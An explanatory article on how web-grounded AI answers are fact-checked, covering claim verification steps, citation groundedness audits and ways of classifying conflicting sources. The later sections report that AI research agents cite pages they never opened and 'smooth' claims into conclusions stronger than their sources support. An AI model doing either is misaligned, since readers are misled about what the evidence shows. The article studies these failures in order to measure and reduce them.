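# How AI answers are verified against the web when sources conflict or are weak

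## How an AI answer is checked against the web

A web-grounded answer is one that a language model writes after searching the web, usually with links to the pages it used. The method is called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). A search system fetches documents, and the model reads them before answering instead of relying only on its training. The most familiar example is Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above Google's ordinary search results. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026) cites Google's figure of more than 2 billion users and describes the product as a custom version of Google's Gemini model that works with the company's ranking system and its database of facts, the Knowledge Graph.

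A traditional search page gives the reader a ranked list of sources to judge. An AI Overview gives the reader one text, written after the system has already judged the sources. Readers can check the text through its links, but opening every link is roughly the same work as a traditional search. The text can be wrong because the model misreports an accurate page or because it faithfully repeats an inaccurate one. Google argues that AI Overviews fabricate less than other language models because the model has to work from retrieved pages. This would reduce misreporting, but it would not stop the model from repeating errors in the pages themselves.

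Hence the interest in checkers, automatic systems that search for evidence on a claim and return a verdict. A claim here is one statement in an answer that can be true or false. The research field, automated fact-checking, is older than chatbots and grew up as a way to help journalists and moderators with rumours and political statements. Lin, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Comprehensive Stage-wise Benchmarking of Large Language Models in Fact-Checking*, divide the work into claim extraction, evidence retrieval and claim verification. A finer breakdown has eight steps:

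1. Split the answer into claims.
2. Fix the criterion for each claim, meaning the single question on which to check it.
3. Write search queries.
4. Retrieve pages.
5. Rank the pages or passages, and filter some out.
6. Label the stance of each one: it supports the claim, refutes it or does neither.
7. Combine the stances.
8. Return a verdict.

### The four verdicts

Older datasets mostly allowed a claim to be supported, refuted or short of evidence. Schlichtkrull, Guo and Vlachos (2023), in *AVeriTeC*, added a fourth label when they assembled 4,568 real claims that 50 fact-checking organisations had already examined. Many later checkers use the same four:

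- **Supported.** A cup of dandelion greens covers 535% of the recommended daily vitamin K and 112% of the vitamin A. (Confirming this took several separate facts and a calculation.)
- **Refuted.** "Shakira is Canadian."
- **Not enough evidence.** Kenya's Covid-19 curfew was the country's first nationwide curfew since independence.
- **Conflicting evidence or cherry-picking.** "Alice has never lost an election", when Alice has only ever run unopposed.

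In both the Shakira and Kenya examples, the person checking finds no page that flatly denies the claim. People have written so much about Shakira, including that she was born in Colombia and holds Colombian citizenship, that a Canadian connection would almost certainly have turned up. But an earlier Kenyan curfew could easily have left no trace online. The lack of evidence therefore refutes the claim about Shakira but leaves the one about Kenya open. Under the AVeriTeC guidelines, the annotator has to judge whether a lack of evidence refutes a claim or leaves it open.

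The fourth label is slightly awkward because it covers claims that are true but misleading as well as pages that disagree. *OpenFC* (Wang, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) defines conflicting evidence more narrowly, as credible and directly relevant evidence that points both ways, with no sufficient basis for resolving the conflict. Under that definition, the checker has to try to settle a disagreement between two pages before applying the label.

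### One claim through all the steps

On 26 October 2020 a story spread that Manchester United midfielder Paul Pogba had quit the French national team over remarks by President Emmanuel Macron. *Resolving Conflicting Evidence in Automated Fact-Checking* (Ge, Wu and colleagues, 2025) opens with this claim, which comes from CONFACT, the paper's dataset of claims on which web pages disagree. Suppose an AI answer about Pogba's career contains this sentence: "Pogba, who won the World Cup with France, retired from international football over President Macron's comments on Islamist terrorism."

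**Splitting.** The World Cup part can stand alone, so it becomes a separate claim. Each claim must make sense on its own, so the checker replaces pronouns with names. One AVeriTeC example, "We have 21 million unemployed young men and women", can't be checked until "we" is replaced with "Nigeria". The rest of the Pogba sentence is harder to split because it contains a retirement, a reason for it, and the remarks that supposedly gave him that reason. Schlichtkrull and colleagues tell annotators to keep such "X because Y" claims whole and judge the causal link. A checker could also split off the retirement and check it first, because if Pogba never retired, the checker doesn't need to look for a reason.

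**The criterion.** The question is then whether Pogba quit the French national team. Writing it down matters because the search will also return many pages about Macron. The president had made remarks that month, which Al Arabiya's *Pogba denies UK tabloid report about quitting France team over Macron comments* (2020) describes as a declaration of war on "Islamist separatism". A page that confirms this is a distractor, meaning a page that is on topic but doesn't help check the claim and may mislead. It matches half the words of the claim but has no bearing on whether Pogba quit.

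**Queries.** Ge and colleagues had the language model GPT-4 turn each claim into a yes-or-no question, which they then sent to Google. The AVeriTeC guidelines forbid human annotators to turn claims into questions this way. Annotators should ask about the underlying facts instead. For a claim about the share of immigrants in the United States in 2017, they should ask how many immigrants lived there that year and how large the population was. If a claim is about an announcement, it helps to ask first where the announcement would have appeared. One annotator, checking a rumour that India's central bank had banned a banknote, first found out how the bank publishes changes to the currency. For the Pogba claim, a checker could similarly look for statements from the player, his club and the French football association.

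A query that repeats a rumour will also match pages that repeat it, so *OpenFC* requires a checker to look for disconfirming evidence as well as support. *Contradiction to Consensus* (2026) does this by searching for the opposite of the claim across Wikipedia, the medical database PubMed and Google. A true opposite can be hard to write. For example, the system turns "5% of perinatal mortality is due to low birth weight" into a statement that 95% is not, which is the same claim. The rewording may still widen the search, but a true opposite has to contradict the claim, as "Pogba remains available for France" contradicts a claim that he is unavailable.

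**Retrieval.** Ge and colleagues single out two of the pages that Google returned for the Pogba claim. One is from Iran's Mehr News Agency, which they quote as saying that Macron's comments "have reportedly persuaded the Manchester United star, Paul Pogba, to quit international football". The other is the BBC's *Paul Pogba*, an article about the player's plan to take legal action over what he called "total fake" reports.

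Systems differ greatly in how many pages they fetch. The pipeline of Lin and colleagues starts from the title and snippet of the top result. Ge and colleagues took the top ten pages. The baseline checker that Schlichtkrull and colleagues built alongside their dataset keeps the documents from the first 30 results. It then searches for questions that a language model generates from the claim and adds any new documents it finds.

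In experiments, researchers also set limits that a checker in everyday use would not need. Wang and colleagues remove pages published after the claim, undated pages and professional fact-checkers' sites, so that their system cannot look up someone else's verdict. A small change in the date cutoff can change which evidence remains. In the Pogba case, the reports and the denial appeared on the same day, so a cutoff by calendar day keeps both, while a cutoff at the hour of the first report would leave only the rumour.

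**Ranking and filtering.** A checker usually cuts pages into passages and keeps the few that best match the claim. The AVeriTeC baseline first keeps the 100 sentences that share the most distinctive keywords with the claim, then narrows them to three. Relevance does little to separate Mehr from the BBC, since both passages address the claim, so the checker also needs some way to judge which source to trust. Ge and colleagues note that Media Bias/Fact Check, a website that rates news outlets, flags Mehr as untrustworthy, and they treat the BBC as highly credible.

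The checker could discard Mehr's page, rank it lower, or keep it and tell the model where it came from. Schlichtkrull and colleagues flagged known misinformation sites in their annotators' search results but did not ban them, reasoning that showing where a false claim began can be part of refuting it.

**Stance.** Ge and colleagues label Mehr's page as supporting the claim that Pogba had decided to quit, and the BBC's as refuting it. Both labels simplify what the pages say. Mehr's sentence contains the word "reportedly", and its headline ends in "report", so the agency was passing on a story without vouching for it. The BBC mostly quotes Pogba, who called the news "100% unfounded", but its headline contains the words of the rumour, so a system that reads only headlines could label the page wrongly. The checker therefore has to settle whether the pages really disagree before it decides how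 to handle the conflict. Here they do, because Mehr passes on a report that Pogba had decided to quit and the BBC carries his denial.

**Combining.** The same two labels can lead to different verdicts, depending on the rule. The AVeriTeC baseline has a fixed one:

| Stances found | Verdict |
|---|---|
| Supporting only | Supported |
| Refuting only | Refuted |
| Both | Conflicting evidence or cherry-picking |
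| Neither | Not enough evidence |

This rule classifies the Pogba claim as conflicting evidence because it takes no account of who published what. A majority vote would tie on two pages, and with more pages it could easily give the wrong result. According to Alt News, an Indian fact-checking site, Middle Eastern outlets including 195sports.com carried the story first, followed by the British tabloid The Sun and then the Indian broadcasters Republic and WION. Neither Pogba nor the French football association had made an official statement at that point. Al Arabiya printed The Sun's explanation that it had reported the story after a sports website published it, and that The Mirror and Mail Online had run it too. Including Mehr, seven named outlets carried the rumour, but they should not be counted as seven independent sources because much of the coverage was repetition.

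A third option is to give all the passages to a language model and ask for an answer directly. The model could then give a player's own statement about his retirement more weight than any number of second-hand reports, as it should. But it may not do so, and there is no written rule to inspect afterwards.

The right label for the claim is "refuted". Pogba denied the story, and Manchester United backed him the same day in *United back Pogba over unfounded reports* (2020). The Sun updated its article and apologised. Under the narrower definition in *OpenFC*, the evidence does not count as conflicting, because there is a good basis for deciding between the pages.

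A checker's verdict can depend on when it stops reading. A checker that stopped after Mehr's page would have returned "supported". One more page brings in the denial, and a few more explain how the false report came about. Older systems fix the amount of reading in advance. Wang and colleagues instead use a trained model that chooses at each step whether to reason further, run another search, open a page or stop with a verdict, up to a limit of 30 searches and page visits. Human annotators for AVeriTeC were told to stop once the questions and answers supported a verdict, or once ten minutes had passed without enough evidence.

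When a checker reads a page also matters. The Sun changed its article after the denial, and Republic and WION altered theirs without saying so, according to Alt News. A checker that visited the same pages a day later might have found different stances.

### Answering and grading

The model that wrote the answer had already faced much the same problem with conflicting and weak sources as the checker that graded it. Its search results also included Mehr and the BBC, and it had to choose which to rely on, what to leave out and when to stop reading.

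A model writing an answer usually starts from an open question, such as why Pogba is missing from a squad, and it controls the wording. It can leave out the retirement story, or write that several outlets reported it and that Pogba denied it. A grader, however, has to label the sentence as it stands. Because its search starts from the claim, the wording of a false claim can lead it to the pages where the falsehood came from. If the writer and grader use the same search engine and both rely on Mehr's page, the grader will confirm the writer's error and mark down a competing answer that got the story right.

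*DeepFact* (2026) grades the claims in long AI-written reports by doing its own web research. For scoring, it merges contradicted and inconclusive claims into a single "unsupported" label, so the Pogba story and the Kenyan curfew would get the same label. That may be good enough for a score, but a reader would want to know which claim is false and which is unresolved.

Grading an AI answer also involves judging its citations, which plain fact-checking does not. Suppose the sentence about Pogba links to Mehr. The citation is more or less accurate, since Mehr did publish that story, but the claim is still false. *CompareDR* (2026), a benchmark for AI research reports, therefore has its grading model judge the citation and the fact separately. The model may use only the originally cited page to judge the citation, but it may use all the collected evidence to judge the fact. The grading instructions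 add, "Do not let supplementary sources repair the original-citation judgment." Under these instructions, a page the grader failed to load also does not count as a contradiction. The Pogba citation would be graded as supported, or as partly supported if the grader marks it down for the missing "reportedly", and the fact would be graded as contradicted.

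## Whether a cited page supports the claim

A claim is grounded if the page cited for it contains the same statement, whether or not the page is right. Groundedness and truth are separate questions, and all four combinations occur:

| | True | False |
|---|---|---|
| Grounded | Ryan Coogler won his first Oscar for the screenplay of *Sinners*. The cited page reports the award in nearly the same words. | Paul Pogba quit the French team over President Macron's remarks. The cited page, from Mehr, passes on that report. |
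| Not grounded | Shakira was born in Colombia. The cited page lists her tour dates and has nothing on her birthplace. | Artemis II is a mission that orbits the Moon. The cited page describes a loop around the Moon without entering orbit. |

Xu and colleagues found the Coogler and Artemis claims in real AI Overviews. The Shakira citation is hypothetical.

A reader who clicks the links can catch both ungrounded claims. The Pogba link is worse than no link, because a careful reader who follows it becomes more confident in a false story.

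### Faithful to a wrong page

The same thing happens with subjects other than football rumours. *Oumi's Study Finds 50% of AI Overviews Untrustworthy* (Webb, 2026) describes an analysis that Oumi, which sells tools for building AI models, did for the New York Times. Part of it compared AI Overviews on the same 158 questions when they ran on Google's Gemini 2 model and later on Gemini 3. Answers that were correct but included at least one claim the linked pages didn't support rose from 37% to 56% of all answers. The technology news site The Decoder gives the same two figures as shares of the *correct* answers, but by Webb's breakdown those shares would be about 42% and 60%. An AI answer that repeated The Decoder's sentence and linked to it would be slightly wrong even though the cited page fully supported it, and only a reader who also checked Webb's breakdown would notice.

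Counting grounded falsehoods is hard because it requires establishing whether every claim is true as well as reading every page. The survey *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) found no benchmark that follows the whole chain from claim to citation to source passage to the reliability of the source. Vykopal, Pikuliak and colleagues (2025) come fairly close in *Assessing Web Search Credibility and Response Groundedness in Chat Assistants*. They took 100 claims that fact-checkers had debunked, on health, climate, the war in Ukraine, US politics and local issues. They put each claim to GPT-4o, GPT-5, Perplexity and Qwen Chat in six phrasings, some written as if by a user checking the claim and others as if by a user who believed it. They then scored the answers three times, first counting support from any cited page, then only from sites with a good credibility rating, and then only from sites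 with a bad one.

| Assistant | Any cited page | Credible sites | Non-credible sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 86.0% | 81.1% | 0.1% |
| GPT-5 | 84.5% | 75.5% | 1.4% |
| GPT-4o | 82.8% | 77.3% | 1.2% |
| Qwen Chat | 74.1% | 71.6% | 1.0% |

Some answers were much worse than the averages in the last column. In Qwen Chat answers that cited at least one non-credible site, about 60% of the facts rested on such sites. On the Ukraine claims, the four assistants together cited around 130 disinformation sources, roughly three quarters of them tied to Russian propaganda outlets.

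The column also only approximates the number of grounded falsehoods, because a site's rating doesn't establish whether a particular statement on it is true. Many sites have no rating, which accounts for much of the gap between the first two columns. Readers also can't simply subtract one column from another. On health claims, Qwen Chat scored higher with credible sites only (80.8%) than with all sites (77.3%), which would be impossible if the model had judged the same evidence both times.

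Two studies from autumn 2026 seem to disagree on whether a claim is more likely to be true when its cited page supports it. In *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents*, Amani, Lee and colleagues (2026) had a language model rate the factuality of individual claims on a five-point scale. ChatGPT's claims averaged 3.47 when the citation right after them supported them, and 2.84 when they matched nothing the search had returned. In *Does the Citation Matter?*, Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026) put 3,611 health questions to Google and graded the AI Overviews against criteria written by physicians. They found no relationship between how well an overview's statements matched their citations and how accurate and complete the overview was. Overviews with no citations did about as well as the rest.

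One possible explanation, which Agnoli and colleagues raise, is that the model writes its answer first and then looks for citations. But the two studies also measured different things. In the health study, missing content accounted for 89% of the lost accuracy points, and citation checks can't detect omissions. Supported statements may therefore still be more likely to be true, even though a well-cited answer can leave out what a patient needs to know.

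### Testing a sentence against its page

Once the answer is split into claims, a groundedness checker loads the cited pages instead of running a new search, and a language model decides whether they support each claim.

The result depends on how much of the page the model is given. Vykopal and colleagues split the cited pages into pieces of 500 characters and gave the model the five pieces closest in meaning to the claim. The model could answer "supported", "contradicted" or "unverifiable". This method takes little compute, but it may miss a qualification that appears three paragraphs away from the main statement. Xu and colleagues gave their model the full text of every cited page they could load. Webb's team used only the passage that Google's link highlights, along with the page's title and address, so support elsewhere on the page didn't count.

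The checker also has to decide which pages go with which sentence, because writers often put one link at the end of a paragraph. *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) tests deep research agents, systems that run many searches and write a long report with citations. Its method applies a link at the end of a passage to every uncited sentence before it. This matches common practice, but a sentence the model wrote from memory may be checked against a page it didn't come from.

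Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *DeepTRACE*, draw up two grids for each answer, with a row for every statement and a column for every source the answer lists. In grid C, a cell is 1 if the statement cites the source and 0 if it doesn't. In grid F, a cell is 1 if the source supports the statement, cited or not. Two scores follow:

- Citation accuracy = Σ(C × F) / ΣC. This is the share of citations that point to a supporting source.
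- Citation thoroughness = Σ(C × F) / ΣF. This is the share of supporting statement–source pairs that the answer actually cites.

In the paper's worked example, four of an answer's seven citations are correct, so its accuracy is 4/7, or 57%. Grid F contains ten supporting pairs, so the answer's thoroughness is 4/10, or 40%.

A statement is unsupported if its row in F has no 1, meaning that none of the sources supports it. The number of unsupported statements does not depend on which source the answer cites for each sentence. If every citation were attached to the wrong sentence, an answer could have no unsupported statements and still have a citation accuracy of zero. A reader would then have to open all the sources to find the one that supports a given sentence.

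### Partial, second-hand and hidden support

Many sentences fall somewhere between supported and unsupported. One AI Overview gave the end time of the 2026 Oscars as around 10:30 p.m. The cited pages had the date and start time, an end time of 10:30 for the 2025 ceremony, and a remark that the show averages three and a half hours. The inference is reasonable, but no page states it. Xu and colleagues call such claims "vague" and count them as supported. Of the 98,020 claims they checked, 4.4% were vague and 11.0% were unsupported. Counting vague claims as unsupported would have raised the unsupported share to 15.4%.

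Onweller and colleagues use a yes-or-no score instead. A citation fails if the page contradicts the facts, lacks them or leaves them uncertain. They also judge each citation separately, so if a sentence takes one fact from each of two pages, both citations could fail even though the pages together support the whole sentence.

A number can match the cited page exactly and still mislead. *Over 10 percent of factual claims in Google's AI search summaries* (Petrova, 2026) reported the 11.0% unsupported share to a wider audience as one claim in nine. But Xu and colleagues had left out pages on Facebook, YouTube, Reddit and similar sites, which are hard to collect automatically. If all those pages supported their claims, the unsupported share would fall to about 5.3%. A checker that only compares figures would mark an AI answer as fully supported even if it gave the 11% without mentioning the excluded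 pages. A better checker would also look for the conditions around the number, and mark the sentence as partly supported if leaving them out changes what a reader would conclude.

An answer that links to Petrova's article for the figure is citing a secondary source. The citation is grounded because the article contains the statement. But any errors or omissions in a secondary source carry over to the answer, as with The Decoder's percentages. The remedy is to follow the link to the original and test the claim there.

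Deep research agents can add a step between the web page and the report by writing notes. In the system used in *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026), some sub-agents write short research notes, and another component writes the report from them. Annotators check the report against the notes, so they don't need to open any web pages. This helps them find which part of the system made a mistake, but a sentence can pass the check even if the note misreports the page.

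A claim can also be supported by a page that the search returned but the answer never cited, which leaves the reader no way to find the support. Amani and colleagues studied conversations donated by 613 users of ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek, which included the search results behind each answer. They also sent 1,000 prompts directly to the companies' models. The citation right after a claim supported it in 30–46% of cases, and other citations in the same answer supported some of the rest. But on ChatGPT, Claude and Grok, 14–53% of claims matched only uncited search results. At least 15–20% matched neither a cited page nor an uncited search result.

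A claim supported only by a search result that the answer doesn't cite is not grounded, because groundedness depends on the cited page. But ChatGPT's claims of this kind averaged 3.33 for factuality, nearly the same as the 3.35 for claims supported by a page cited elsewhere in the answer. A checker with access to the search log should probably report these claims as badly cited, without judging whether they are true. A checker that sees only the answer and its links can't distinguish them from claims the model made up.

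Some agents cite pages they have never opened. Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett (2026), in *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents*, found that GPT Luna 5.6 opened 19% of the pages it cited in its research reports and Claude Sonnet 5 only 2%. For the rest, Luna relied on search extracts with a median length of 585 characters. An extract that short can support a sentence, but the agent won't have seen any caveats further down the page.

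### What the audits found

In recent audits, the share of claims or citations that pass ranges from under a third to almost nine tenths:

| Audit | Answers tested | Pages that could count as support | Share supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | AI Overviews on trending searches | Any page cited in the overview | 89% of claims |
| Vykopal and colleagues | Chat assistants on debunked claims | Pages cited in the answer | 74–86% of claims |
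| Webb | AI Overviews on hard factual questions | Only the highlighted passages | 67% of claims |
| Agnoli and colleagues | AI Overviews on health questions | Pages cited for the statement | 57% of cited statements |
| Onweller and colleagues | Reports by 11 leading models | Each cited page on its own | 39–77% of citations |
| Narayanan Venkit and colleagues | AI search and deep research products | Each cited page on its own | 31–79% of citations |
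| Amani and colleagues | Chat agents on ordinary users' prompts | The citation right after the claim | 30–46% of claims |

Audits use different questions and judging models, but much of the spread in their results probably comes from which citations they count, shown in the third column. An audit will find more support if it counts any cited page than if it counts only the page linked beside the sentence.

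The "one in nine" figure comes from the most generous of these rules. Xu and colleagues ran 55,393 trending searches between 13 March and 21 April 2026, and 7,583 of them produced an AI Overview. The figure combines the 7.0% of claims where no cited page mentioned the matter, the 2.7% that a cited page contradicted, and the 1.4% on which the cited pages disagreed with one another. An overview contains about 13 claims on average, so even a small share of unsupported claims affects most overviews, and only 42% had support for every claim.

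Some of the 11% were surely correct when Google produced them. In the climate category, only 48% of claims matched, mainly because weather pages had changed by the time the researchers loaded them. However, when people rechecked 100 of the model's verdicts, they found two mistakes, both too lenient. A true rate between 5% and 11% seems plausible for this kind of search. Choosing better sources wouldn't necessarily lower it, since the researchers found that source quality and summary accuracy were largely unrelated.

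The audits disagree most on health. Xu and colleagues found support for 95% of claims in health overviews, while Agnoli and colleagues found support for 57% of cited statements. The first figure is based on only 74 overviews. The second comes from questions that averaged 44 words, far longer than most searches, and from a judging model that was stricter than human coders. On a sample of 100 statements, the coders accepted 67% and the model accepted 54%. Correcting for this strictness raised the result from 47% to 57%, with a confidence interval from 45% to 69%.

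Agnoli and colleagues also suggest that harder questions explain part of the gap. That may be true, but in their data support fell only from 52% on the least complex questions to 46% on the most complex. The calculation excluded factual claims with no citation, which made up 20.8% of all statements in the health overviews.

In Webb's figures, 91% of 1,609 AI Overviews running on Gemini 3 answered the question correctly, but only 39% were both correct and fully supported by the pages they linked to. An overview counts as correct if it gets the requested fact right, but as fully supported only if the linked pages support every claim in it. Google objected that the questions, from OpenAI's SimpleQA dataset, don't resemble real searches and that some of the reference answers are wrong. The first objection limits how far the figures apply to everyday use. Errors in the reference answers would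 affect the 91% figure but have little bearing on whether the linked pages support the text.

Citations in long research reports support their claims less often, and readers are unlikely to notice because most of the links work and lead to relevant pages. Onweller and colleagues gave 130 research questions to 14 models. For the 11 leading models, at least 94% of links worked and at least 80% of the pages were on the right topic. But the cited page supported the claim for 77% of citations by Claude Opus 4.5, the best of the 11, and 39% by GPT-5 Mini, the worst.

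The same team then varied how many tool calls, such as searches and page visits, two of the models could make. As the number rose from 2 to 150, GPT-5.4's score fell from 79% to 17% and Claude Opus 4.6's from 80% to 58%. The team attributes this to information overload. Their scoring may contribute, because the judge sees one page at a time and tends to fail sentences that combine several pages, which are likely to be more common in reports built from more pages.

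DeepTRACE, an older study, tested nine systems on 303 questions in August 2025. Citation accuracy was 79% for GPT-5's deep research mode and 31% for its ordinary web search. These scores are rough because the judging model's correlation with human labels was only 0.62, and some results are hard to reconcile. For example, Perplexity's deep research mode supposedly left 97.5% of its relevant statements without support from any listed source, yet 58% of its citations were accurate.

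The Tow Center's test of eight AI search tools is older still. Columbia Journalism Review published it in March 2025 as *AI Search Has a Citation Problem*. All eight tools were bad at citing news. These results are now of historical interest, though people still quote them as if they described current products. Webb's comparison of Gemini 2 and Gemini 3, only months apart, shows that such results go out of date quickly and don't always improve.

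### Conclusions that go beyond their sources

A report can pass a sentence-by-sentence check and still overstate its evidence. Singha Roy and colleagues call this smoothing. A smoothed claim is a conclusion drawn from several sources, at least some of which support part of it, but it is stronger or broader than the evidence as a whole warrants. The authors describe three recurring forms:

- **Unsupported composition.** One report concluded that three techniques for making AI models cheaper to run would, together, keep even very large models fast. Each had worked in some settings, but no source had tested the combination.
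- **Scope expansion.** Another report described a family of image-recognition models as needing far fewer parameters and being less prone to overfitting. The sources had found lower training costs in particular comparisons, and they included evidence that these models can overfit more when data is scarce.
- **Premature closure.** A third stated that a method for training on data from separate institutions "fundamentally resolves" the problem of the data being uneven. According to the sources, it reduces the problem.

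An ordinary support check looks for a passage that agrees with the claim, so it would find one for each of these. Singha Roy and colleagues therefore have two agents read every cited page, one looking for support and the other for anything that limits or contradicts the claim. They group the findings by topic, and a model scores the claim from 1 (no smoothing) to 5. They treat a score of 3 or more as materially misleading. On one set of research questions, 27% of claims by GPT Sol 5.6 reached that level, compared with 52% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 93% for Gemini Deep Research.

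Individual scores are unreliable. A human annotator agreed with the model on 62% of the claims it scored 3 or more. But noise is unlikely to explain a gap as wide as the one between Sol and Gemini. The wording of the question also matters. Asking which of two approaches is more promising pushes the agent to pick one and drop the qualifications.

Telling the agent to match its wording to the evidence reduced smoothing a little, as did giving it the full text of the cited pages with web search switched off. Doing both together cut the share of materially misleading claims from 29% to 12% for Luna and from 61% to 25% for Sonnet 5. The new reports mostly kept the same conclusions and restored the conditions that the sources had attached to them.

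## Whether two sources really contradict each other

Two sources contradict each other on a criterion only if they cannot both be right about it. They have to describe the same attribute of the same thing, at the same time and place, and use the key words in the same sense. If any of these differs, the sources may address different questions.

Cattan, Jacovi and colleagues (2025), in *DRAGged into CONFLICTS*, use a handy test: could one person reasonably agree with all the answers at once? These examples come from their collection of questions and Google results:

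| Question | Answers found | What differs |
|---|---|---|
| What is the meaning of CI in police? | Confidential Informant; Circle Inspector | The thing |
| When did Toyota first come? | 1933; 1937; 1955 | The attribute |
| How many countries have recognized same-sex marriage? | 35; 37; 38 | The time |
| Is public transportation faster than driving in cities? | Yes; no | The place |
| Who has the biggest airport? | Saudi Arabia; the United States | The definition |
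| When did the Titanic set sail? | 10 April 1912; April 1912 | Only the precision |
| When did season 5 of *Prison Break* come out? | 4 April 2017; 30 May 2017 | Nothing, so this is a real contradiction |

The Toyota years seem to conflict only in the snippets on Google's results page. Cattan and colleagues found that the years in the full articles belonged to different events, such as the start of a company division or the release of a car. Toyota began as the car division of a loom maker in 1933 and became a separate company in 1937. A checker that reads only snippets will find contradictions that don't exist. For their experiments, the team added to each snippet the most relevant passage from its page, up to 512 tokens (a few hundred words).

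Sources can appear to disagree about which airport is the biggest because the question is ambiguous. King Fahd International Airport in Saudi Arabia covers nearly 300 square miles, more than any other airport, while Hartsfield-Jackson in Atlanta handles the most passengers. If the claim is that King Fahd is the largest airport *by area*, a page about Atlanta's passenger numbers is irrelevant. A precise criterion removes many apparent contradictions before the checker has to resolve them. If the claim is only that an airport is the "biggest", the checker has to pick a definition or allow for both.

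The marriage counts are harder to judge. One page lists 32 countries by 2022, then Andorra, Estonia and Greece, for a total of 35. Another gives "currently 37" and a third "only 38". Each number could have been right when it was written, and they don't conflict if each applies to a different date. But undated numbers read as statements about today, and at most one of these can be right. Cattan and colleagues classify this as a conflict because the question is about the present. A checker should date each figure before comparing them. If two counts for the same date still differ, they may use different definitions. For example, including Taiwan adds one to the total.

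The *Prison Break* pages do contradict each other about when the season came out. It premiered on 4 April, and the other date given, 30 May, is when the last episode aired. Cattan and colleagues classify the case as misinformation, a label that covers honest mistakes as well as deliberate falsehoods.

Some pages don't answer the question. One result for the Titanic question gives 11 April, but that is the date the ship anchored at Queenstown in Ireland. Similarly, a writer's view that the best peaches come from a farm in California doesn't conflict with a page on the fruit's Chinese origin.

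The test is least clear for advice and research findings. For example, one page reports small studies in which fasting reduced diabetes patients' need for insulin, and another advises people with diabetes not to fast. A cautious doctor could accept both. But a third page calls fasting an effective treatment for type 2 diabetes, which is much harder to reconcile with the advice.

A checker also can't find contradictions just by looking for pages with different wording. Search systems commonly match texts by their embeddings, lists of numbers that represent what a text is about. "Pogba has quit the French team" and "Pogba has not quit the French team" are about the same thing, so their embeddings are likely to be close. In *Seeing through the Conflict*, Ye, Chen and colleagues (2026) took 5,000 facts from the database Wikidata and produced a paraphrase, a contradiction and an unrelated sentence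 for each. The embeddings of the three kinds of sentence overlapped in the smaller of two standard embedding models and only began to separate in the larger one. The team could separate the three groups with a simple trained projection, so the embeddings did contain some information about contradiction, but a checker that relies on raw similarity will miss it.

### Five types of conflict

A checker that has found a difference still has to decide what to do about it, and the right response depends on the cause. Giving both sides makes sense for fasting and diabetes. For the *Prison Break* date it would give a mistake the same standing as the fact. Cattan and colleagues therefore sort questions into five types and set out how an answer should handle each. Their dataset, CONFLICTS, contains 458 questions:

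| Type | Questions | What the answer should do |
|---|---|---|
| No conflict | 161 | Answer directly, without adding doubt |
| Complementary information | 115 | Combine the answers, without presenting them as a debate |
| Conflicting opinions or research outcomes | 115 | Describe the disagreement and summarise each view neutrally |
| Outdated information | 62 | Give the latest information, and mention older figures only as older |
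| Misinformation | 5 | Ignore the wrong source and answer from reliable ones |

One question in the dataset asks how many people have visited the International Space Station. A poor answer gave 258 as of May 2022 and added that other sources had "over 260", as though the sources disagreed. A better one gave 279 as of March 2024 and listed the older totals with their dates.

Cattan and colleagues count 297 of the questions (65%) as conflicts, including the complementary type, where all the answers can be right. Without that type, 182 questions (40%) remain. The fixed rule in the AVeriTeC baseline would probably return "conflicting evidence" for most of those 182, although questions of the outdated and misinformation types have a correct answer that a checker could find.

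Two annotators with linguistic training independently read about nine search results per question to label it, then discussed any disagreements. A third expert reviewed the outcome. Giving each question only one label is a simplification, since the marriage counts, for instance, could differ because of both time and definition.

The researchers warn that the mix of types reflects the questions they selected and may not match what people find when they search. They drew on existing datasets of fast-changing facts, questions that depend on time or place, unambiguous factual questions and controversial yes-or-no questions. A dataset that deliberately includes fast-changing facts will contain many outdated pages.

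The figure of five for misinformation should be read with the same caution. Cattan and colleagues suggest that false pages are rare among the top ten results because search engines rank them lower. That may be true for ordinary questions, but none of the datasets they used was designed to collect rumours. A checker often starts from a false claim, as with Pogba, so it is likely to encounter misinformation far more often than five times in 458.

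*Benchmarking LLM's Capability in Reasoning over Conflicting Web References* (Yuan, Kong and colleagues, 2026) reports a higher share of contradictions in a larger dataset, ConfRAG. The retrieved text contained explicit contradictions for 57.2% of the dataset's 1,814 real questions. Neither percentage is a good estimate for the web as a whole, because the two teams chose different questions and defined conflict differently.

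### Whether models can tell the types apart

Cattan and colleagues gave the questions and search results to five language models, one of them both with and without extra reasoning. One of the five, Gemini 2.5 Flash, then judged whether each answer handled the sources as the type of conflict required. When the researchers only told the models to answer from the search results, 59–68% of answers met this standard. When they also told the models the correct conflict type, the share rose to 88–91%, an average gain of about 24 points.

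In practice, nobody knows the correct type in advance. When the model had to predict the type before answering, the average gain was only 9 points. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, predicted the type correctly for 65.3% of questions.

The 24 points also measure how the answers presented the evidence, not whether they were right. On questions with a single correct answer, the models included that answer about 87–92% of the time, whether or not they were told the type. The judge marked each answer against its type, so telling the model the type also told it what the judge would look for.

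Much of the gain came from questions on which sources hold conflicting opinions. Gemini 2.5 Flash with extra reasoning handled only 36.2% of these properly under the ordinary instruction, compared with 74–83% for the other types. Its answers tended to give only one view or lean heavily towards one. When the model predicted the question's type before answering, the score rose to 73.3%, and when it was given the correct type, the score rose to 87.9%. By a rough calculation, opinion questions account for 13 of the 21 points this model gained overall.

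*Do We Need an LLM to Know Why Sources Conflict?* (Khatri, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) repeated the exercise in October 2026 with newer models, on 406 of the questions. Gemini 3.8 Flash identified 70.0% of the types correctly. More thinking didn't help, and it scored 66.7% at the default thinking level. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 61.3% in the same test, so progress has been fairly slow compared with other AI benchmarks. Some of the remaining errors may be defensible, because complementary answers and opposing opinions can be hard to tell apart.

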